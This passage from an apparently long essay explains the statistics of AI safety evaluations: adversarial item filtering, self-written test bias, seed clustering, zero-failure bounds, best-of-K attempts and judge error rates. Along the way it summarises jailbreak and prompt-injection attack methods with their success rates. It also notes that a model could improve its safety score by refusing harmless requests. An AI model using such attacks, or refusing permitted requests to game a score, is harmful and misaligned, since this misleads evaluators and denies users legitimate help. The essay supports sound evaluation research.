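This table assumes that each item is equally hard for all models of the same ability. Real models also have individual weaknesses, and a filter selects items that exploit the reference model's. Suppose half of the variance in difficulty is common to all models and half is specific to each model. The reference model still fails 30% of the unfiltered items and 41% of the filtered ones. An equally safe model also fails 30% of the unfiltered items, but only 36% of the filtered ones, because some of them exploit weaknesses it doesn't have. If all the variance is specific to each model, the second model fails 30% of the items in both suites, and the filter makes the suite harder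 only for the reference model.

This can make an update look like progress when the new version is no safer than the old one. Suppose retraining removes a model's peculiar weaknesses and creates as many new ones elsewhere. Its failure rate on the filtered suite drops from 41% to 36%, or from 100% to 36% if the developer's baseline is the run used to select the items. Rerunning the old model would correct the baseline to 41%, but the new version would still appear five points better.

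A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt will fail every filtered item again on a rerun. The tester then can't tell from the rerun how much of the failure rate comes from the filtering, and needs results from other models.

### What filtering did to real rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested such filters on an earlier generation of language models. The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on an adversary model's internal representations of the items and drops the items that most of the classifiers get right. They ran it with 18 different adversaries on four test sets, then tested separately trained versions of the same 18 models on the remaining items.

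Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. On MNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence bears on the truth of another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Scores on MNLI and a similar test clustered between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank by several places. On the two commonsense tests, the order also varied with the adversary, though stronger models still tended to rank higher.

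Phang and colleagues found that when the adversary used to filter the items and the test-taker came from the same pretrained model, the test-taker usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They also found that stronger adversaries left more items on which human annotators disagreed. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many are mislabelled, the filter has made the suite less able to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, as well as more difficult.

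Human writers can produce the same effect. For the ANLI test set, crowdworkers wrote items to fool a particular model and saw at once whether they had succeeded. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on those items, while most other models scored about at chance. Difficulty alone should lower a model's score only to chance, so the writers had probably found weaknesses peculiar to RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues had only two such collections to study and were cautious about how general this effect is.

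### Attacks aimed at older models

The GPT-6 Astra card includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. The prompts came from attacker models that targeted past GPT models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, and calls this "expected" given how the prompts were made.

Astra may therefore lead because it is more robust in general, because its training taught it to recognise prompts from these particular attackers, or because the prompts exploit weaknesses specific to the older models. In the last case, a new model would do better even if it were no more robust in general.

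OpenAI addressed the second possibility, that Astra is familiar with the training attacker, by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. If Astra resists that half as well as the other, familiarity is unlikely to explain its resistance. But both halves target past models rather than Astra, and using a held-out attacker doesn't correct for that.

A fairer comparison would let the same attackers work against each model with the same budget. OpenAI's multiturn evaluation comes closer to this because its attackers adjust their strategy to the tested model's responses. Astra also improved on earlier models in this evaluation, against attackers that were not used in its training. This is evidence that Astra is more robust, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain on the static suite. The drawback of adaptive attackers is that each model gets different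 prompts, so testers can't compare models item by item.

### Tests that favour their author

Using a model to filter test items tends to raise that model's failure rate on the test. Without a filter, a language model tends to do unusually well on a test it wrote.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of maths and language understanding, then had all seven take each test. To adjust for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of all seven. A model's ratio was higher on its own test than on a human-written benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. The difference in maths is about a tenth of the group's average accuracy.

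Most of the advantage a model had on test items it wrote itself came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and gets credit for it. In maths, Yuan and colleagues measured a bias of 0.092 from wrong keys, 0.025 from the choice of questions and 0.021 from the style of writing. Many safety prompts have no answer key, so the advantage may be smaller on those prompts. It could return if the model that generates the prompts also writes the rules for scoring each response.

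*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found, without relying on answer keys, that models have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for all three to translate from languages such as Bemba and Aymara into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a rank, and each model came first on its own test.

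Lack of variety in the generated texts seems to be part of the cause. Although the prompt asked for diversity, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across different topics, and each model could translate its own habitual phrasing more accurately. Xu and colleagues chose languages for which models have little training data. They expect less bias in widely used languages, where models write more varied text.

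Using several generators brings results closer to those from human-written benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers, then combined the tests, giving less weight to tests that seemed more biased. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

Neither study used safety prompts, so the size of the effect in safety evaluations is unknown. Its direction is also uncertain. If a developer uses its own model to write the prompts, that favours the developer's models, but keeping only the prompts they fail raises their failure rate.

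### Item families

Educational testers use automatic item generation to make many items while controlling their difficulty. A specialist writes an item model, a template with parts that a program can vary. Features meant to change the difficulty are called radicals, and the others are called incidentals. Items that differ only in incidentals form a family, and testers intend them to be interchangeable.

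Suppose a scenario requires an AI agent to free up space on a user's computer. Whether the files are backed up and whether the user has clearly allowed deletion would be radicals. The user's name and the folder names would be incidentals.

If the incidentals don't matter, the tester can calibrate the family instead of each item, using responses to all the siblings to estimate one difficulty and one discrimination. This helps when only a few models are available for calibration. The tester can also add new siblings to the suite without calibrating them separately.

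If the differences between siblings matter somewhat, the tester can estimate the family's average difficulty and spread. Suppose the average is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and every sibling has discrimination *a* = 1. A model with ability θ = 1 fails about 30% of the family's items, but it fails a sibling with difficulty *b* = −1 only 12% of the time and one with *b* = 1 50% of the time. A tester who calibrated only the harder sibling and applied the result to the whole family would predict a failure rate of 50%. With 25 randomly chosen siblings and precise estimates for each, the standard error of the family's average difficulty would be 0.2.

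Peh and colleagues argue that a change which is incidental for people can act as a radical for an AI. They were designing a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, and needed tasks that the assistant couldn't complete alone. When given one task all at once, the assistant made a telltale mistake in 9 runs out of 10. They then added six facts to the materials to close some gaps. This made no difference to the human part of the task, but the assistant's mistake rate fell to 4 in 10. When they gave the assistant the task in pieces, it still made the mistake every time.

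This result comes from one task and one model, and if each rate comes from ten runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the argument applies even more directly to safety evaluations, where the AI is the test-taker. An item's difficulty may depend on its radicals, its incidentals and the model being tested, and wording that makes the item easier for one model may not help another.

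Peh and colleagues conclude that designers must test every generated variant separately, instead of testing once per template. A safety tester would then lose much of the benefit of family calibration, because the template would still produce items easily, but each item would need its own responses from a group of models.

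## Which population of items does a failure rate describe?

A tester who runs a generator twice gets two different lists of prompts. The model will usually fail a slightly different share of each, because one list happens to contain more hard items. This difference matters if the tester wants to describe the model's behaviour on everything the generator could have written, rather than on one list.

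Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) gave these two quantities separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Subtracting either from 1 gives the matching failure rate. If *p*ᵢ is a model's chance of failing item *i*, the benchmark failure rate is the average of *p*ᵢ over the benchmark's items, and the generalized failure rate is its average over the item population.

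An observed failure rate estimates both the rate on the listed items and the rate across all the items the generator could produce, but with different margins of error. Suppose two models, A and B, each always give the same response when a prompt is repeated. On a list of 100 items, only A fails five, only B fails nine, and both fail another five, so A fails 10% and B fails 14%. B's failure rate on this list is exactly four points higher, and rerunning the test would give the same result. As an estimate for the population, though, the gap has a standard error of 3.7 points, and B could well fail less often than A on another list from the same generator.

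Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the estimates for GPQA-Diamond. Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy were similar, but the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy were wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

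The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item results divided by √*n*, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer who reports ordinary error bars is therefore making a claim about a larger population of items, perhaps without meaning to. Anyone who expects a failure rate to carry over to a different suite also needs the generalized rate. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model refused 100 particular requests can use the benchmark rate.

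### Difficulty as a random draw

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. Psychologists had the same idea much earlier. De Boeck (2008) traces it to the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a 1973 name for the mistake of testing people on one sample of language and forgetting that another sample could have given a different result.

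A generalized linear mixed model, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend, builds the draw into the analysis. In its simplest form,

log-odds that model *m* responds safely to item *i* = θₘ − *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The left half is the Rasch model. In an ordinary Rasch calibration, each difficulty can be a separate unknown. Here the difficulties are random effects drawn from a bell curve, and the software estimates the curve's mean μ and standard deviation τ (either the ability scale or the difficulty scale still needs a fixed zero). As *Item Response Theory* explains, the standard models already fit this framework if the analyst treats the test-takers' abilities as random draws. *Fitting Bayesian item response models in Stata and Stan* (2016) treats both abilities and difficulties that way. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues show how to fit such models in R, a free statistics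 program, in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*. The two-parameter model doesn't fit the framework because it multiplies ability by an unknown discrimination, and a linear model can only add unknowns.

The bell curve also gives a finite difficulty to items that every model passes, by pulling their estimates towards those of the other items.

Once the software has estimated the curve, averaging the failure probability over it gives the generalized failure rate. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, a model at θ = 1 fails 26.9% of items of average difficulty but 30.3% of the population. In NIST's comparison, this method gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. However, it requires extra assumptions, such as that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which would fit badly if half of a suite were trivial and the other half nearly impossible.

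NIST also compared its estimated difficulties with the levels that GPQA-Diamond's writers had assigned to their questions, from hard undergraduate to expert. The median difficulty was almost the same at each level, though chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels are wrong even for people. Either way, specifying that an item population is "40% expert level" doesn't determine how hard it is for a language model.

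### Variation between and within items

A model's results vary for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If each item gets one run, the variance of a result splits exactly into these parts:

average *p* × (1 − average *p*) = variance of *p* between items + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within items.

For the model at θ = 1 and the bell curve above, the total is 0.211, of which 0.033 is between items and 0.178 within them. Running each item several times shrinks only the part within items. For 100 independent items, the standard errors are:

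| Runs per item | For this list | For the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 points |

The last 1.8 points come from having only 100 items, and only more items can reduce them.

The best balance between new questions and repeated runs differs between tasks. NIST compared two parts of BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more between questions. A tester adding runs should lean towards new questions for Penguins, and would gain more from repeats on Formal Fallacies.

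Testers sometimes set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that repeated runs agree. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, scores on a true/false test have a variance of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

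### A thousand prompts from twenty seeds

All these standard errors assume independent items, but generated items often aren't independent. For example, a tester can write 20 seed prompts and have a language model turn each into 50 variants. The model being tested will tend to pass or fail variants of the same seed together.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that lies between seeds. It is 0 if variants of one seed are no more alike than any other items, and 1 if all the variants of a seed give the same result. With *m* variants per seed, the variance of the failure rate is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

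design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect.

For 1,000 prompts from 20 seeds with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the effective sample size is about 64. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 8% to 12% to roughly 3% to 17%.

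Language models can generate more variants at almost no cost, but this hardly improves precision, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ, which is 67 here. Generating ten times as many variants per seed would raise the effective sample size from 64 to 66, whereas spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 40 seeds would raise it to 122.

The size of ρ depends on what the items share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many school maths problems from each template. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both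 cases, so they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

Coding tasks from the same software project had far less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 projects, the median correlation was only 0.034. The table sets these results beside Miller's figures for reading and maths benchmarks:

| Test | What related items share | Standard error multiplied by |
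|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 problems from each of 10 templates | Template | 3.5 |
| DROP (reading) | Passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths) | Same question in different languages | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 20 tasks from each of 2 projects | Software project | 1.25 |
| RACE-H (reading) | Passage | 1.10 |

None of these is a safety suite. Rewordings of one jailbreak prompt seem closer to the maths templates than to the coding projects, but testers would have to measure that.

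A suite with only a few seeds may not provide enough information to estimate ρ, the correlation between items from the same seed. Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole templates, but with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Taking ρ from earlier results on other questions worked better. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the resulting design effect brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

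Estimates of ρ can also be wrong. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts, and estimated ρ at about 0.9, the design effect at about 40 and the effective sample size at about 130. But if ρ were 0.9, a model would get nearly all the questions from a rule right or nearly all of them wrong, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across rules would be above 0.4. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size nearer 500, still only about a tenth of the 5,180 questions used to compare the models.

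Whichever figure is right, clustering changed the conclusion about DiagnosticIQ's leading models. When De Silva and colleagues rated the models from head-to-head results and treated every question as independent, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly led its two closest rivals. When they counted each rule as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was statistically significant.

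Clustering sometimes affects a comparison between two models less than it affects a single model's score. If a seed is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the gap between them, and only seeds that favour one model add noise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, into 14 subjects and examined nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. The median design effect for the gap was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5 because most of the gap came from a few subjects.

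Published suites often don't record which seed an item came from. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by text similarity instead, and finds that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent items than their length suggests. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, so a generator's own records of seeds and templates would be a better basis for grouping.

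### Saying what the rate estimates

Error bars show how far a sample may be from its population. They don't show whether the population is the right one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between attack success rates fail on this second point. An attack success rate, they say, is an estimate of a probability, and testers have to define that probability before they can ask whether two estimates of it are comparable. The definition has three parts:

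- success criteria, which settle what counts as an undesirable response to a given request (a judge only approximates these);
- a goal distribution, which gives the harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each one is;
- conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of attempts.

Two tests with no items in common can estimate the same probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a tester would need different prompts in English and French but could apply one definition to both. Conversely, rates from a single suite may not be comparable. If a model fails more of the adult-content items than the hate items, the adult-content items may have been easier to exploit. The comparison would make sense if both sets of items were samples of real user requests, because the rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves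 on each kind of request in use.

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had written ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Chu and colleagues had reported that models complied with many of the prompts without any jailbreak. This baseline success rate ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many did not violate the policies, such as an adult-content prompt requesting tips on using adult dating apps.

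They checked the ten prompts about political activities in detail against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several of the borderline prompts began with "Can you" and could be read as questions about the model's abilities. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 treated the question as one about marketing. Ten prompts are too few to estimate what share of all 160 are harmless, but they are enough to undermine the original study's conclusion that models were especially vulnerable on political activities.

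Harmless items in a test suite can hide differences in the failures a tester cares about. Suppose 30% of a suite's prompts are harmless, every model answers them, and the judge counts each answer as a failure. A model that fails 5% of the harmful prompts then has an overall failure rate of 33.5%, and one that fails 10% has a rate of 37%. The second model is twice as likely to fail on a harmful prompt, but the published rates look nearly the same. Worse, a model can improve its safety score by refusing harmless prompts, such as questions about dating apps.

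### When nothing fails

Testers hope that more dangerous failures will be rarer, and many suites end with no failures. The usual formula for the standard error, √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), then gives zero, as if the tester knew the failure rate exactly.

A better approach is to ask which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. A model with a true failure rate of *p* passes *n* independent items with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

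*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to the sizes of existing suites. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and zero failures on it would mean that the failure rate is probably below 0.57%. Zero failures in 2,100 items would lower the bound to 0.14%.

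Passing all 520 items is weak evidence against rare failures. A model that fails one time in 1,000 would still pass them all 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of a clean result below 5% takes 2,995 items for that model, and about 300,000 for one that fails one time in 100,000.

Kaur also works out how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose a developer says an update has halved the failure rate. If the old rate was 1%, then 520 passes are about 14 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, which is strong evidence. If the old rate was 0.1%, the same passes are only 1.3 times as likely.

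These bounds also assume independent items. A run without failures gives no information about whether failures cluster, so the tester has to get ρ from another source. For our 1,000 prompts from 20 seeds, the bound is 0.3% if all the prompts are independent and 14% if the variants of a seed always give the same result. With ρ = 0.3, putting the effective sample of 64 into the formula gives 4.6%, but Kaur warns this is only a rough approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, lets each seed have its own failure rate and gives a bound of about 1.9%.

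### More items from the wrong population

Adding items, or even seeds, narrows the confidence interval around the failure rate for the population the items come from. If a tester cares about a different population, the extra items can make the result more misleading. Suppose a model fails 10% of everything a generator could write, but only 5% of the requests the tester cares about. With 100 independent items, a typical interval runs from about 4% to 16%, which happens to include 5%. With 10,000 items, it runs from 9.4% to 10.6% and excludes 5%.

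Kaur points out that even zero failures on one population put no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two. All of a model's failures could come from a kind of request that the generator almost never writes but users often send.

Kaur also compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Since the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to measure this, and thinks building one should take priority over making the benchmarks bigger.

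When testers know how their items differ from the population they care about, they can sometimes correct for it. In Qiu's coding experiments, picking software projects at random and then drawing the same number of tasks from each gave small projects too much weight, which lowered the average score by three to four points. Reweighting the tasks to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulties removed most of the error. Qiu could do this because the full benchmark was a known list of 500 tasks, and other systems' results showed how hard each one was. A safety tester rarely has such a list of the requests a model will receive, and no weighting can make up for a kind of request missing from the suite.

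## How do repeated attempts and judges change the rate?

Two testers can give the same model the same list of items and still report different failure rates. One might try each item once, while the other tries it a hundred times and counts the item as failed if any response is unsafe. Or they might collect identical responses but use judges who disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### A hundred chances to fail

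Suppose a model responds unsafely to an item with probability *p*, independently on each attempt. All *K* responses are safe with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so if one unsafe response is enough, the model fails the item with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 100, that is 63%.

Extra attempts have much the same effect as a harder item. Let *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) be the odds of failure on one attempt. The odds of at least one failure in *K* attempts are (1 + *o*)ᴷ − 1, which is close to *Ko* when *Ko* is small. Multiplying the odds by *K* adds ln *K* to the log-odds. In the two-parameter model the log-odds of failure are *a*(*b* − θ), so this is equivalent to raising the difficulty *b* by ln *K*/*a*. For an item with *a* = 1, going from one attempt to 100 adds about 4.6 units of difficulty.

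| Failure rate, one attempt | Failure rate, 100 attempts | Rise in log-odds (ln 100 = 4.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.66 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 5.14 |
| 10% | 99.997% | 12.7 |

The approximation fails once *p* is large enough that a failure becomes likely within the *K* attempts.

A tester could instead count an attack as successful only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this because it studies how reliable jailbreaks are. The rate is then *p*ᴷ, which falls as attempts increase. If *p* = 50% and *K* = 5, the model fails the item 97% of the time under the "any" rule and 3% of the time under the "all" rule.

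### 0.89 against 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed two of these quantities. Yangsibo Huang and others had tested jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method, GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The Generation Exploitation score came from collecting 392 responses to each harmful request, having a scoring model pick the most promising one, and giving only that one to the judge. The GCG score came from a single response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between the two scores, 0.89 and 0.31, doesn't show which method is better. GCG tried up to 500 versions of each prompt during its search, and Chouldechova and colleagues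 suggest that using the best of 392 of those would have been a fairer comparison.

They then reran the experiment on the same model with 49 responses per prompt at each temperature setting. The success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures when they judged one response per prompt, but it rose with temperature when they judged the best of 49. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success over repeated attempts.

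In another test they used no jailbreak. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and counted a prompt as successful if any response was. The success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for this model with one response per prompt, and 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, each of which had about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 0.6. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the judges weren't identical and many of the prompts were harmless anyway. But a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should be called effective only if it beats 50 tries of the plain prompt.

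Even metrics with the same name can follow different rules. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts that at least one attack breaks, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each break a different tenth of the prompts, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%.

### The same average, a different spread

Extra attempts can change which of two models has the higher failure rate on a suite, even though they can't change which is more likely to fail a single item. If a model has probability *p* of failing an item on one attempt, its chance of failing at least once in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, which always rises with *p*. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of failing each item, while model B has a 50% chance on a fifth of the items and never fails the rest. On one attempt, A's failure rate is 5% and B's is 10%. With ten attempts, A fails at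 least once on about 40% of the items and B on about 20%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two attack methods, both tested on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests from HarmBench. An attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization did worse on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

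Testers who can't run 1,000 attempts might try to calculate the result from fewer. Putting the suite's average *p* into the formula overestimates the result when items vary, because extra attempts add nothing for items that have already failed and little for items that almost never fail. Putting each item's observed rate into the formula underestimates it. An item with *p* = 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, so the tester would usually predict that it never fails, yet it has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used observed rates from 100 attempts, they predicted 77% for the random attack instead of 93%. Fitting a beta distribution to the spread of *p* across items raised the prediction to 89%, and reduced the average error over 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge from 12 points to 1.7.

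Some developers now publish results for several values of *K*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a prompt injection benchmark in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. (In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read.) Gray Swan ran the benchmark and found these attack success rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
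| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate in every column. But a reader who compared its 15-attempt rate (1.0%) from one document with Opus 5's one-attempt rate (0.4%) from another would wrongly conclude that Opus 5 does better.

The same card reports another test, in which a trained attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios (78%). A safety filter had redirected most of these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so both figures mainly describe that model. If every attempt had had a 9.26% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, so some must have been much harder to break than others. A stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios for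 both Opus 5 with extended reasoning and Sonnet 5 without it. The two models look equally robust by that count, but 91% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 40% against Sonnet 5.

The appropriate *K* depends on what the attacker can do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends repeated attempts when an attacker can easily retry. On five hijacking tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. Anthropic counters that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target, and that every extra attempt makes detection more likely. Neither argument supports using one *K* for all evaluations, because someone who sends an agent a single poisoned email makes far fewer attempts than someone who runs an open model at home can.

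### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Let α be a model's true failure rate, meaning the share of its responses that are unsafe by the standard the tester intended. A judge has two error rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that the judge marks as unsafe.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that the judge marks as unsafe.

Marked responses come from both groups. Unsafe responses that the judge catches make up TPR × α of the total, and safe ones that it wrongly flags make up FPR × (1 − α). So

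expected observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Yet one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. These are the error counts per 100 responses that produce those figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 50 | 50 |
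| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 12 | 5 |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Observed failures | 46 | 60 |

A judge's missed failures lower the observed failure rate, and its false alarms raise it. The observed rate is correct only if these errors cancel out. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so two equally accurate judges can have very different proportions of misses and false alarms.

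False alarms matter most when failures are rare, as they are for most current models. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has an expected observed rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded failures are false alarms. Halving the true rate to 0.5% lowers the expected observed rate only to 2.4%.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, and one flag is enough to fail an item. With 100 attempts per item, a model that never responds unsafely will still be marked as failing about 63% of items.

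If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This recovers 0.5 for both systems in the example, but only if each system's result is corrected with its own error rates. Correcting B's result with A's error rates would give 0.73.

Judges' error rates do differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

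### Eight judges, one set of responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of a harmful response, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the judging model to determine what counted as harmful.

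The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used two attacks with AdvBench's 520 harmful requests on two older open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They gave all 2,080 responses to eight automated judges from the papers. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers trained to spot harmful content, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. For one of the attacks, GCG, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand.

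All eight judges agreed on 928 of the GCG responses, nearly all of them safe. But the disputed 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller considered successful attacks, so the judges disagreed mainly where the failure rate was decided. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable, and six judges put them within a point of each other. The other two pointed in opposite directions. The following counts, worked out from the paper's totals, show why:

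| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by human label | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier: caught / false alarms | 17 / 6 | 10 / 0 |
| HarmBench classifier: failure rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation: caught / false alarms | 7 / 11 | 6 / 34 |
| OpenAI Moderation: failure rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |

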